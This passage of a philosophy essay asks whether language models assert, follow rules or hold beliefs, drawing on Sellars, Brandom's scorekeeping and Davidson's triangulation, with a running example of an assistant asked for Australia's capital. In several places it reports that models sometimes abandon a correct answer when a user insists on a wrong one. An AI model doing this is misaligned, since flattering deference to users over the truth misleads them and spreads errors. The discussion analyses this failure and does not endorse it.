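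Post-training is closer to what parents do. A team decides that the assistant ought to name Canberra as Australia's capital and ought not to contradict itself, then works out how to bring this about, which is how Sellars's trainers reason. Worked examples resemble a parent's demonstrations, and rankings resemble approval. On tasks with checkable answers, the training strengthens whatever led to the right answer, even if a wrong one is more common in print. The approval often comes from a reward model or some other program, but the comparison still holds because the people who built the program had in mind the pattern of behavior they wanted.

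One large difference is that parents correct a child while doing things with her, and she keeps the lesson, whereas developers correct a network in a separate phase before they release it. A user's later corrections do not normally change the weights, so a correction about Canberra in one conversation may not carry over to the next.

Which of the three kinds of move a model can make depends on the system. A text-only model can make moves within language. Given "All men are mortal", it can produce "No non-mortals are men". It never perceives grass, but Sellars also counts classifying a piece of writing as the sentence "2 + 2 = 4" as an entry into language, since written words are things in the world too. He counts saying "2 + 2 = 4" after "I will say '2 + 2 = 4'" as a departure. So a model that can identify a line of input as French, and can announce a list and then write one, shows all three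 patterns with text. For everything else, it depends on entries that other people made. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, summarises a reply by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, who points out that people also rely on experts to talk meaningfully about black holes, with which they have had no contact themselves. That is true, though those people have had contact with other things.

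A model that also takes images as input can respond to a photograph of a lawn with "This is green". It is in the same position as John under the lamps, because the colours in a photograph depend on the light and the camera. To meet Sellars's condition for knowledge, it would have to withdraw the report if it learned that the photographer had used a green filter, and it would need some evidence that its reports are usually right. Unlike Jones, who can cite memories of his childhood, it has no memories of its training to cite. But developers can include test results in its input that show how reliable its reports are.

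An agent also makes departures. In the Canberra exchange, it might write that it will look the matter up and then output a search request. On Sellars's account, this counts as a departure because training has made the deed follow the words reliably, which is what developers train agents to do. The surrounding program runs the search and the model only writes, but that matters no more than the fact that a woman's nerves and muscles carry out her raising her hand. An agent that takes images as input therefore shows all three patterns, and whoever thinks it is outside the space of reasons must hold that its behavior can fit these patterns without counting as moves in that space.

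### The rule-following objection

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) is the usual source for this thought. A teacher trains a pupil to write the series of even numbers, and the pupil does well as far as 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote before 1,000 fits the rule "add two up to 1,000 and four after that", so the regularity in his past behaviour cannot show that 1,004 is a mistake. A formula in his head would not help either, because he would need a second rule to apply it correctly, a third to apply the second, and so on.

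Brandom calls the attempt to explain rules by regularities "regularism" and the attempt to explain them by formulas "regulism". Because both attempts fail, he concludes that people follow rules only within a practice in which they treat one another's steps as correct or incorrect. Sellars had already remarked that if every uniformity counted as following a rule, thunder would be following a rule when it came after lightning.

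The article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" turns this against language models. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends the article and reports its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. What a claim means consists in what follows from it and what it rules out.
2. These relations are norms, and norms exist only in practices whose participants hold one another to what they say and assess it as correct or incorrect.
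3. So to understand a claim, a speaker must follow such norms and not merely behave in conformity with them.
4. Training gives a language model only statistical regularities about which tokens occur together.
5. Conforming to regularities, however complex, is not following norms.
6. Therefore language models do not understand what they produce.

The article goes on to deny that they assert anything, and calls their outputs simulations of assertion.

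Premise 4 is wrong about current systems, because on checkable tasks correctness determines what training strengthens. Sambrotta mentions post-training but says its norms remain "fundamentally statistical", without explaining why a test of correctness should count as a statistical norm. He also lists Q-LoRA among the methods of correction, but Q-LoRA is a way to save memory while adjusting the weights and doesn't determine what the corrections are. The premise also commits the redescription fallacy, and Kelly objects to the phrase "pattern matching" on the same ground in *Beyond Pattern Matching*.

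The argument does not need premise 4, since premise 5 would apply even to a network whose training rewarded only truth. If rule-following is social, the argument must drop premise 4. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, relies on Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have found out whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. He infers that following a rule is not a matter of inner representations of any kind, and so not of computation. If he is right, statistics in the weights cannot disqualify a language model, any more than chemistry in the neurons disqualifies a person.

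### What the learner is supposed to gain

Sellars's child also begins by conforming to a rule without knowing that there is one. She says "green" in front of the lawn because her parents have trained her to. If a speaker who starts this way could never come to make claims, nobody would ever have made one. Anyone who raises the rule-following objection must therefore explain what the child gains that the model lacks.

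Sambrotta locates the difference in how adults treat the child. Besides marking her noises right or wrong, they treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. This treatment may be necessary for learning to speak, but it can't be sufficient, because parents talk to a baby this way long before she is saying anything. If it were sufficient, users could turn an assistant into a speaker just by demanding that it defend "Canberra". The learner must also be able to take up the role that others offer her, so the objection depends on what this ability consists in.

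In the 2023 article, Sambrotta answers that a responsible system must be able to learn from its mistakes when others sanction it, and that machines cannot appreciate a sanction as a punishment because they cannot suffer. Post-training does make models improve in response to failure, so his argument depends on whether the relevant kind of learning requires suffering. Yet earlier in the article he says it is hard to maintain that understanding language requires any particular subjective experience. If it does not, it is unclear why learning a language should require the experience of being punished. Sellars's trainers need only strengthen some tendencies and weaken others, which is possible without pain.

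Sellars's own answer is that the child learns to criticise what people say, including what she says herself. This ability also starts as trained behaviour. She learns to say "That's wrong" of a sentence much as she learned to say "green" of a lawn, and his account never adds a new kind of ingredient. This makes it hard to use the account to exclude language models on principle. Current assistants find errors in proofs, and developers often train models on rankings produced by other models. A reasoning model that considers the answer "Sydney" and drops it before replying is correcting its own text.

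By Sellars's standard, the weakness of these systems is that they do not always follow the patterns consistently. An assistant that would correct a stranger's mistake about Australia's capital may still abandon "Canberra" when a user says "surely Sydney" and gives no reason. Tom's contradictions were grounds for doubting that he was saying "not" at all, and a model's inconsistencies could raise the same doubt. But people also give in to confident friends, and Sellars never specifies how often a speaker can slip before her noises stop being words. On this reading, making claims could be a matter of degree, and a better-trained model might make them where a worse one did not.

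A critic can reply that a model's self-criticism is only more conformity, at a higher level. The same is true of the child's self-criticism, unless she goes beyond conformity because of her standing among other speakers and not because of any further ability. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes this line, arguing that a model's outputs enter the practice when people assess them, but that the model doesn't keep track of what anyone has committed themselves to. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, treats giving reasons and asking others for theirs as a game, and holds that any AI system able to play it belongs in the space of reasons, however complex its network is. Both papers start from Brandom, but they disagree about what a player must be able to do.

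## Brandom: asserting as taking on commitments

Robert Brandom, a younger colleague of Sellars at the University of Pittsburgh, adopted Sellars's idea that making a claim is a move in a practice of justification. Brandom's main book, *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes what such a move does.

In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Brandom (2018) describes asserting as "exercising one's authority to make oneself responsible". Suppose a woman tells a friend that the last train leaves at eleven. By saying so, she commits herself to the claim and whatever follows from it. She also licenses her friend to rely on it, so he can plan his evening around it, repeat it to others, and refer them to her if they ask how he knows. In return, she accepts responsibility for defending the claim if anyone has grounds to doubt it.

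A speaker is entitled to a claim if she has the right to make it. The woman may have read the timetable, or she may have asked a station guard and can pass any challenge on to him. People normally presume that a speaker is entitled to what she says until somebody objects, and an objector may have to defend his objection too. If her friend says "No, it leaves at ten", he has made his own claim, and she can ask for his reasons. Without this arrangement, every reason would need a further reason before anyone could rely on it.

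Commitments and entitlements are normative statuses, like debts. A man who forgets that he owes his sister fifty pounds still owes it. Similarly, the woman is committed to claims she may never have considered, such as the claim that anyone who arrives at a quarter past eleven will have missed the last train. If she denies this, her friend can point out that it follows from what she said.

He can do so because he has been keeping track of what every speaker is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. Each participant keeps such a record and updates it with each new claim. There is no official record, and two people's records can differ because they work out consequences using their own beliefs. If someone says that a berry is red, a listener who thinks it is a raspberry will conclude that it is ripe, but one who thinks it is a blackberry will conclude that it isn't.

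### Consequence and incompatibility

One of Brandom's examples is a copper coin. Someone who claims that the coin is copper is committed to its conducting electricity and to its melting if it gets hotter than about 1,084°C. She can't also be entitled to claim that it is an electrical insulator. For Brandom, relations like these give the word "copper" its meaning. He distinguishes three:

- *p* commits a speaker to *q* if anyone committed to *p* is thereby committed to *q*, as with "The coin is copper" and "It conducts electricity".
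- *p* entitles a speaker to *q* if anyone entitled to *p* is, other things being equal, also entitled to *q*. "This is a dry, well-made match" entitles her to "It will light if someone strikes it". It doesn't commit her to that, since she may know that there is no oxygen in the room.
- *p* is incompatible with *q* if commitment to *p* rules out entitlement to *q*, as with "The coin is copper" and "It is an insulator".

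A person can claim that a coin is both copper and an insulator, even though no coin can be both. People often have incompatible commitments like these without noticing. They can't be entitled to both, so someone who notices the conflict ought to give up at least one.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses the same idea in a proposal for measuring how stable a model's claims are. For example, someone who claims that Paris is the capital of France is committed to France being a sovereign country and Paris being a city in it, and cannot coherently deny either while maintaining the claim.

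### The parrot and the burning house

Brandom imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, perhaps as reliably as a person would. But the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet" or as incompatible with "That's green", so in Brandom's terms it labels things without describing them.

To show what a mere label lacks, Brandom imagines a wand that lights up only when it points at something "grivey". Someone could use it without ever making a mistake, and find out that cats are grivey and dogs are not, but have no idea what she had found out about cats. Similarly, someone clearing an attic can't draw conclusions from the coloured stickers on the boxes until she learns that red means "throw away".

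The distinction also affects what a listener can do with the words. If the parrot squawks, the listener can conclude that something red is nearby, as he could from a light sensor. If John says the traffic light is red, the listener can use *what John said* as a premise and ask John to defend it.

Some real parrots may be able to do more with labels than the parrot in Brandom's example. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg worked for thirty years with an African grey called Alex, who learned labels for more than fifty objects and seven colours. He could also say whether two objects differed in colour or in shape, which suggests at least that he grouped red with green as colours. The line between labelling and describing may be less clear than Brandom's example suggests.

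Claims also have practical consequences. Suppose a two-year-old announces "The house is on fire" and sits down to play with her bricks. Her parents may go and look, as they would if a smoke alarm went off, but they will doubt that she understands what she said. Someone who understands the sentence knows that everyone should get out, and that cold, clear air in every room is a reason to think it false.

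A text-only language model is almost the opposite of the parrot. It can produce text stating what follows from something being red and what that rules out, but it has never responded to anything red. An image classifier, which only attaches names to pictures, is closer to the parrot, and making it more sophisticated would not change that. Brandom says that learning to detect complicated combinations of features gives a system only compound labels, unless something follows from applying them. He accepts, though, that people apply some concepts, such as *gene* and *quark*, only by inference. For a text-only model, *red* would have to be such a concept.

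The practical consequences are less of an obstacle. An assistant can't run out of a burning house, but it doesn't need to, because it isn't in one. If a user mentions that his house is on fire and asks for help with a job application, an assistant that understands him will tell him to get out and call the fire brigade. One that starts on the application has failed to understand him, like the child with her bricks.

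### The Canberra exchange as a score sheet

Suppose an onlooker keeps score of the exchange between the user and the assistant, and treats the assistant as a player. She doesn't know the capital of Australia, but she assumes that a country has only one capital. Her score sheet covers both ways the exchange can end.

| Move | The assistant's score | The user's score |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for the capital of Australia. | No commitments yet. | Committed to Australia's having a capital. |
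| The assistant answers "Canberra". | Committed to Canberra's being the capital, and therefore to Sydney's not being the capital. Presumed entitled. | Licensed to rely on the answer and repeat it. |
| The user says "Surely Sydney". | Still committed. Now needs to give a reason. | Committed to Sydney's being the capital, and therefore to Canberra's not being the capital. Also needs to give a reason. |
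| *Either* the assistant keeps to Canberra. It says that the federal parliament sits there and that people often pick Sydney because it is the largest city. | Committed to these further claims as well. Entitled to "Canberra", unless the user can challenge its reasons. | Still committed to Sydney, but not entitled to it without a reason. |
| *Or* the assistant apologises and agrees. | Has withdrawn "Canberra" and is committed to "Sydney". Entitled to it only if the user is. | No more entitled to "Sydney" than before. |

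If the assistant keeps to its answer, the remark about parliament supports that answer without settling the matter. The fact that parliament sits in Canberra *entitles* a speaker to say that Canberra is the capital but doesn't *commit* her to it, because a parliament can sit outside the capital. The Dutch parliament, for example, sits in The Hague, though the capital is Amsterdam. The remark about Sydney's size suggests why the user thinks what he does and why that reason isn't good enough, but it isn't evidence that Canberra is the capital. Taken at face value, the remark about Sydney shows the assistant keeping score on the user.

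Anyone may take back a claim, but if the assistant gives way, it also takes on a new commitment that it can defend only by referring to the user, who has given no reason. If the user later tells a friend that the capital is Sydney and that the assistant confirmed it, the user and the assistant will each be relying on the other, and neither will have any grounds. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how such an error spreads. A claim that goes beyond the speaker's entitlement still licenses readers to reason from it, and nobody will hold the speaker accountable for the conclusions they reach.

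Experiments show that models sometimes give way like this. By Brandom's standards, that makes them bad players but doesn't rule them out as players. But if an assistant dropped every claim at the first sign of displeasure, the onlooker would have little use for a score sheet, because nothing on it would constrain what the assistant said next.

### Sapience without sentience

Brandom uses the distinction between sentience and sapience to describe how the parrot differs from a person who reports that something is red. Both are sentient, which means they can perceive and feel, but only the person is sapient and can use concepts and make claims. A thermometer is neither. Brandom does not rule out that something could be sapient without being sentient. He says his approach should help people understand the prospects for artificial sapience in computers, which he takes not to be sentient because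 they are not alive.

The philosopher Ryan Simonelli argued in 2026 that language models make this a real possibility. In steps, the argument is:

1. To understand a sentence is to have mastered its inferential role, which means being able to tell in practice what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes.
2. These relations shape what people write, because people argue, explain and correct one another in writing.
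3. A system trained on enough text can therefore master inferential roles.
4. Training on text does not require the system to perceive or feel anything.
5. Therefore a system could understand sentences without being sentient.

The word "red" is a difficulty for premise 3. Brandom counts the ability to respond to red things as part of mastering the concept, and text alone cannot provide that ability. A defender can reply that a system can learn a lot about perception from text. If a red ball is in front of Ann and the light is good, Ann can see that the ball is red, and a system that has never seen anything can learn to draw this inference. People who are blind from birth also know a great deal about colours. The text-only system still cannot report a colour on its own authority. That is a gap in its grasp of "red", but it hardly affects its grasp of "Canberra is the capital of Australia".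 Nobody can see that a city is a capital just by looking at it, and most people learned this fact from a book or a teacher.

Premise 1 matters more for the question of assertion. Mastering an inferential role is a skill, and having it doesn't by itself give a speaker the status of being committed, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't put someone in the middle of a game. So even if Simonelli is right that a language model could understand "Canberra is the capital", it might not commit itself to anything by producing the sentence.

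The same gap affects *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa 2024), which offers a theory of what a model's words mean. The usual theory is distributional semantics, on which a word's meaning is the pattern of contexts it occurs in. Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's inferentialism explains the models better. One advantage, in their view, is that Brandom explains content by the norms of language and not by what goes on in a speaker's mind. A philosopher can therefore apply his theory to a model without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

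They reject the rival theory that a sentence's meaning is the condition under which it is true, because they think it would imply that language models produce language without meaning, which they find counterintuitive. But anyone who thinks the output is meaningless will not find this a problem. Language models are evidence for inferentialism only if there is some reason, independent of inferentialism, to think their words have meaning.

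Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on the human ratings used in post-training. The theory fits poorly with Brandom's distinction between what is correct and what everybody takes to be correct. The answer "Sydney" would still have been wrong if every rater had preferred it.

Marchettoni cares whether a system can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, not whether anyone can follow what happens inside it. The woman who says the train leaves at eleven owes her friend her grounds, such as the timetable, and not a description of her neurons. Marchettoni thinks this reopens the debate about whether algorithms have to be transparent. A bank that used a model to decide on loans, for example, might ask it to justify a refusal, as it would ask a loan officer. But a loan officer who justifies a refusal has to apply the same reasons to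 the next applicant or explain the difference. A model's justification would be worth much less if it did not bind the model in this way.

### Keeping score on something that keeps none

Those who deny that models are bound by commitments can accept everything on the onlooker's score sheet. They add, as *Asymmetric Communication* does, that only the people are keeping score. A theatre-goer can keep the same kind of score on Hamlet and notice that he has contradicted himself, though there is nobody she could challenge about it.

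*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes participating in norms from being used by people who participate in them. It holds that a language model can't have commitments or responsibilities because these presuppose conscious agency and mental states. This view is possible, but it reverses Brandom's order of explanation, since he explains belief in terms of the practice of undertaking and attributing commitments. A follower of his who makes consciousness a condition for having commitments needs to explain its role in that practice.

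Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, requires self-consciousness and gives a reason. He distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to follow norms and adjust after a correction, from norm-responsibility, the ability to recognise a claim as one's own and oneself as bound by it. He credits language models with norm-sensitivity only. He calls their outputs "commitment-apt", because they work as claims in a conversation, but he thinks that the commitments belong to the people who develop, deploy and use the model. (Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady base an argument about assertion on a related point about responsibility.)

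Leighton's example reverses the Canberra exchange. The assistant says that the capital is Sydney, the user corrects it, and it apologises and agrees on Canberra. Since the correction may not carry over to the next conversation, Leighton infers that the assistant never really changed its mind. But forgetting a commitment doesn't mean it never existed. The man who forgot his debt still owes his sister fifty pounds, and an assistant that forgot its correction could have been committed to "Canberra" while the conversation lasted. The forgetting does make it unclear who could be held to the claim the next day, because by then the same network is running thousands of conversations with no trace of this one.

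Leighton replies that memory would not be enough, because a system that retrieves its earlier statements treats them as more text and does not feel any pressure to reconcile them with what it says now. We can't easily establish whether a system feels that pressure, but we can test whether it reconciles the statements. We could show it what it said yesterday and see whether it defends the claim, retracts it or ignores the conflict. Leighton describes models that reach opposite conclusions in separate conversations, which is a different test because neither conversation contains the other's conclusion. He also says that the lack of norm-responsibility is not an engineering deficiency, yet he limits his analysis to current designs. The distinction between the two capacities may well be conceptual, but we would still have to investigate a particular system to find out which of them it has.

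Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, put a model under this kind of pressure within a single conversation. In November 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He read the answer as undertaking four commitments:

- adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies;
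- AI companions can give "genuine comfort" to isolated people;
- they also carry real risks, such as dependency and loss of privacy;
- a ban would therefore be disproportionate, and regulation is the right response.

He then asked Claude to reconsider the question in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Claude agreed that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that social media and dating apps raise similar concerns and governments regulate them without banning them. Muhammad objects that this comparison needs a defence. If companies design companions to exploit lonely people, the users' choice may not be as free as the original answer assumed.

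Finally, he stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude said this would conflict with its earlier claims, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it spoke only conditionally and never said its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described how a rational agent would revise its commitments without revising its own.

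This was one conversation with one model, and Muhammad grants that the test is narrow and his standard strict. His scoring of the last answer is also questionable. He had produced no studies, so asserting their findings outright on his word alone would have been the same fault as switching to "Sydney" because a user sounded sure. Claude also didn't have to give up the claim about comfort, since something can comfort people and harm them in the long run, as alcohol does. A different scorekeeper could therefore conclude that Claude didn't have to withdraw anything. The criticism of the comparison with social media is stronger, but it shows only that Claude gave a weak argument, which people in the space of reasons often do.

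### Whether treatment confers the status

Muhammad treated Claude as a single speaker with a score because users treat it that way. How people treat one another matters a great deal to Brandom because he thinks normative statuses exist only where people take one another to have them. On his view, there would be no promises if nobody had ever held anyone to one.

Treating something as committed can't be enough to make it so, though. People could demand reasons from a pack of tarot cards, and the cards would not become committed to anything. Caligula is said to have planned to make his horse a consul, but the title would not have enabled the horse to do a consul's work.

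One could say instead that the treatment has to be appropriate. Leighton similarly says that for a symbol to be about the world, people must treat it as being about the world and be *entitled* to do so. But entitlement is itself a normative status. If it also comes from how people treat one another, we have to ask again what makes that treatment appropriate. And if treating the assistant as committed is appropriate only when it is committed, the explanation is circular.

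Brandom, who takes the idea from Hegel, adds that the recognition has to be mutual. A person belongs to a community of speakers if the people she recognises as speakers also recognise her. This excludes the tarot cards, which don't recognise anyone. It also means that critics of language models should look at whether a model attributes commitments to others and acknowledges its own. When the assistant explains why people mistake Sydney for the capital, it appears to attribute a commitment to the user. When it says "I was wrong", it appears to acknowledge one of its own. But these replies count as attributing and acknowledging only if the assistant is already a participant. Otherwise they only have the right form.

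Sambrotta concludes that sophisticated behaviour can't show that a model participates in discursive practice, because discursive understanding depends on normative statuses that current models lack. But if those statuses depend on participation, the claim that models lack them presupposes that models do not participate.

Brandom can accept some circularity, because he doesn't claim to explain norms in non-normative terms. The circularity does little harm among people who already recognise one another. A child can also gain recognition gradually, since adults treat her as a speaker before she is one. The circularity is more of a problem when people disagree about a new candidate. Users who hold the assistant to its word will count "I was wrong" as an acknowledgement, while critics will count it as more output. On Brandom's account, neither side can settle the matter by pointing to something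 in the exchange that the other has overlooked.

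## Davidson: belief, other speakers and a shared world

The onlooker who keeps score on the Canberra exchange sees only what the user and the assistant write. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought that to find out what a speaker believes, an interpreter must also see how the speaker's words connect with things they can both perceive. Like Brandom, Davidson held that only a creature that deals with other speakers can have beliefs, but he gave the world beyond the conversation a much larger part in explaining belief.

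### The argument of "Rational Animals"

Davidson's 1982 essay "Rational Animals" argues that thought requires language. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, quotes its three premises, which come to this:

1. Any propositional attitude, such as hoping or fearing that something is so, requires a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.
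4. Therefore only a creature with a language has any propositional attitudes.

In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) illustrates the thought behind premise 1 with a computer that stores an airline timetable. A traveller can learn from it that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8.30. But the computer doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Someone could easily add these facts, but they would bring in further concepts, and the computer would need much of the basic information people have before anyone could credit it with a single belief.

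Premise 2 is the least obvious. Davidson supports it with the experience of surprise. A man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, and finds the pocket empty, realises that his belief was false. He must therefore have some idea of the difference between what he believes and what is so. The lecture notes *Donald Davidson* contrast this with a male wasp that tries to mate with a hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. The wasp never discovers its mistake, and it is doubtful that it had a false belief rather than no belief. The coin example shows that anyone who is surprised in this way has the concept of belief, but not that every believer can be surprised in this way. Davidson accepts that his view implies that dogs and infants have no beliefs.

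To support premise 3, Davidson argues that interpreting other people gives a speaker a use for the concept. Suppose an interpreter notices that Karla accepts a certain sentence of her language when it is raining. To conclude that it means "It is raining", he has to assume that she is usually right about the weather and that her beliefs mostly fit together. Davidson calls these two assumptions the principle of charity, and they sometimes conflict. If Karla says the sentence while a sprinkler is wetting the window, the interpreter may make better sense of her by supposing she is mistaken. So he needs to distinguish what Karla believes from what is so.

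This shows at most that communication is enough for the concept. Davidson admits that he has no proof that it is necessary, and offers an analogy instead. A man who could not move from one spot would know the direction of a distant tree but not its distance. If he could walk, he could measure the angle to the tree from both ends of a baseline and work out the distance from the two angles and the baseline's length. Surveyors call this triangulation. Davidson suggests that the idea of an objective world also requires two positions, one for each of two speakers, with their shared language as the baseline.

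Davidson aimed the argument at creatures that do not speak, but language models easily write about false beliefs, as a base model does when it continues the story of Linda and David. If producing such sentences counts as having a language, "Rational Animals" gives no reason to deny that the models have beliefs. Whether it counts depends on what makes a sentence someone's own remark about something, a question he took up in 1991.

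### Triangulation

In the later essays, triangulation is a process that two creatures go through, and it serves two purposes. The first is to settle what a thought is about. A woman's thought "There's a cow" is about cows because cows have typically caused thoughts like it. But the chain of causes also includes the cow's ancestors, the light that travels from the cow to her eyes, and the response of her retinas. All of these regularly precede thoughts like hers, so something has to explain why her thought is about the cow and not about a pattern on her retinas.

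Davidson answers that a second person picks out which link in the causal chain a belief is about. When a child and her mother look at a table and both say "table", one chain of causes leads to the child and another to the mother, and the two chains meet at the table. If they also notice each other's responses, each can connect the other's response with the table.

The second task is to give a creature the idea that it could be wrong. In the lecture notes' example, two small monkeys scream and climb a tree when they see a lion, and each learns to climb when it hears the other scream. In poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other can see that this response does not fit the animal. A lone monkey that made the same mistake would suffer for it but would have no other response to compare with its own.

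Davidson does not think this is enough for thought. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, explains that Davidson calls such cases primitive triangulation, and his example is two lionesses hunting a gazelle while watching both it and each other. Thought requires linguistic triangulation, in which the creatures talk about the object.

One reason for the stronger requirement is that a response can be indeterminate in two ways, which Verheggen calls the distance problem and the aspect problem. The distance problem is that the creature could be responding to different links in the chain, such as the cow or the retinas. The aspect problem remains even if the creature is responding to something across the room, because this could be the table, its colour, its shape or the wood it is made of. Davidson thinks primitive triangulation solves only the distance problem. Verheggen thinks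 that problem hardly exists, since we can rightly describe even a solitary animal as responding to things around it. She bases the case for a second speaker on the aspect problem.

### Whether it takes two

Ludwig doubts that a second person picks out a single cause. Suppose two people are watching the television news and both exclaim. The picture on the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal that produced the picture, the activity in the studio and the events the reporter was describing. Watching every night would not narrow down the causes, because the signal is there every night too. Likewise, whatever produced the cow is also a common cause of what two people say about it. The second person rules out the retinas as the cause, because the two people do not share them, but rules out none of the causes further back.

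A second person does not settle which causes or responses count as similar either. Davidson says that humans naturally find certain things alike, partly because of how they evolved, and sort causes and responses accordingly. Ludwig objects that this appeals to facts about the interpreter's own mind, whereas Davidson set out to ground thought in facts that anyone could observe without presupposing any thoughts. Davidson's appeal also assumes that the other creature finds the same things alike. This is a reasonable assumption about another human, but not about every possible thinker, since some animals detect magnetic fields and others rely on smell.

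Ludwig also argues that one creature can get the idea of error on its own. A walker thinks she sees a man on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, she sees only a small withered tree. She knows that men don't turn into trees and that withered trees don't spring up in minutes, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. She has compared two of her own perspectives on the hillside.

On Verheggen's account, someone who had never spoken to anybody could not do this, because she could settle the conflict however she liked. She might decide that she had been wrong, or that her word for men also covers withered trees at a distance. Two speakers who disagree have to reach an agreement that neither can dictate. Once they agree on what "man" means, it is no longer up to them whether there is a man on the hillside. So Verheggen thinks the two tasks of triangulation are inseparable. Speakers can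 fix what a word is about only if they have the idea of getting it wrong, and they acquire both together.

It isn't clear why a hermit could not do the same. She could decide what her word covers and later discover that she had misapplied it. Verheggen can reply that her decision would bind her only for as long as she liked, but two speakers can also revise their agreement whenever they both like. The argument makes a good case that we usually get the idea of error from other people, but a weaker case that we could not get it any other way.

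Critics also object that the two creatures must already think in order to triangulate. If they fix what their words are about by discussing it, some of their words must already be about something. Verheggen accepts that the account is circular but denies that this is a fault, because Davidson was stating a condition that every thinker must meet, not explaining how thought could arise from something that involves no thought. The condition is to have talked with someone else about things they shared. On this account, a system that fails the condition has no thoughts, but meeting it isn't enough to show that a system has any.

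### Swampman and Turing's test

Davidson discussed machines in two essays published in 1990, and in neither did he say that a machine could not think. "Turing's Test" examines Alan Turing's 1950 proposal, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Programs can do well on this test for bad reasons. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, recalls a 1991 contest in which a program called PC Therapist persuaded five of ten judges that it was human, although its whimsical remarks did not add up to a coherent conversation.

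Davidson changes Turing's test so that the interrogator questions a single machine and has to decide whether it thinks. If it answers in perfect English, the interrogator can infer that thought lies behind the answers, but the thought may be the programmer's. The programmer may have known what the words stood for and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then have a meaning, but the machine would mean nothing by them. To find out whether the machine means anything, the interrogator must see how its words depend on events that both of them can observe. Davidson objects that Turing's interrogator sees too little of what is outside the machine, not that Turing relies on outward evidence.

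Even watching the machine respond to its surroundings may not be enough. An engineer could give it a camera and program it to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. The engineer's knowledge of dogs is part of the machine's history, but it doesn't follow that the machine knows anything about dogs. Davidson says a computer with no experience of dogs can't mean *dog* by the word "dog". An interrogator who doesn't know the machine's history has to watch it long enough to see it build up a history.

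Davidson's best-known thought experiment, Swampman, isolates this requirement that a thinker have a past. He introduced it in 1987 and retold it in the second essay, "Representation and Interpretation". Lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, produces a physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson says it has no thoughts, because it has no history of learning about things by encountering them. Presumably it would acquire such a history, and with it some thoughts, if it lived among people for a while. Its strange origin is not his objection, since he says he would still think his best friend was a person if the friend turned out to have hatched from an egg or to be made of silicon.

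This is hard to accept, because Swampman would do whatever Davidson would have done. Ludwig argues that having a concept depends on what someone can do, not on how they came to be able to do it. He also points out that Davidson's own interpreter could interpret a creature without knowing its past, if he knew everything it was disposed to do in its surroundings. If Ludwig is right, a machine's history is at most evidence about its thoughts, not a condition for having them.

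"Representation and Interpretation" also argues that nobody could find out what a machine thinks just by reading its program. A program specifies how the machine handles symbols, but not what they stand for. Davidson allows that a system can contain representations of information, goals and strategies without having the information or the goals. To find beliefs, an interpreter has to find a pattern that is largely rational by his own standards, and a description of circuits doesn't contain those standards. For example, a woman who believes that Tahiti is east of Honolulu ought to believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and if she seems to deny this, the interpreter has probably misunderstood her.

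Some who want to interpret a system from scratch reject this restriction. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who uses only behaviour, with a proposal by the philosopher David Lewis that lets the interpreter use any physical facts about the system. Lewis's version fits current research on the mechanisms inside neural networks. The difference matters when a system's only behaviour is text.

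### A base model, a rated model and a coding agent

Akoğlan applies Davidson's criticism of Turing to language models and concludes that they do not overcome it, because thought, on Davidson's view, is social and communicative. But some language models lack more of this social and communicative side than others. The corners of Davidson's triangle are a learner, another speaker and a thing in the world. Its sides are each speaker's responses to the thing and the two speakers' responses to each other.

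A base model trained only on text lacks the side of Davidson's triangle that connects the learner to the world. People who wrote about Canberra were responding to the city, or to other people who had seen it, but the model responds only to what they wrote. The side between the speakers is also incomplete, because the writers affect the model but never respond to anything it does. The training algorithm corrects the model, but it is not a second speaker, because it only compares the model's prediction with the token in the text, whether or not the writer was right.

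So nothing settles which link in the chain the model's output is about, whether the city, the writers' experience of it, their sentences or the tokens in the training file. An interpreter of Lewis's kind could look inside the network for an answer, and take Othello-GPT's internal record of the board as evidence that the model's states are about the board and not just lists of moves. Davidson could reply that containing a representation of the board does not yet give the network a belief about it.

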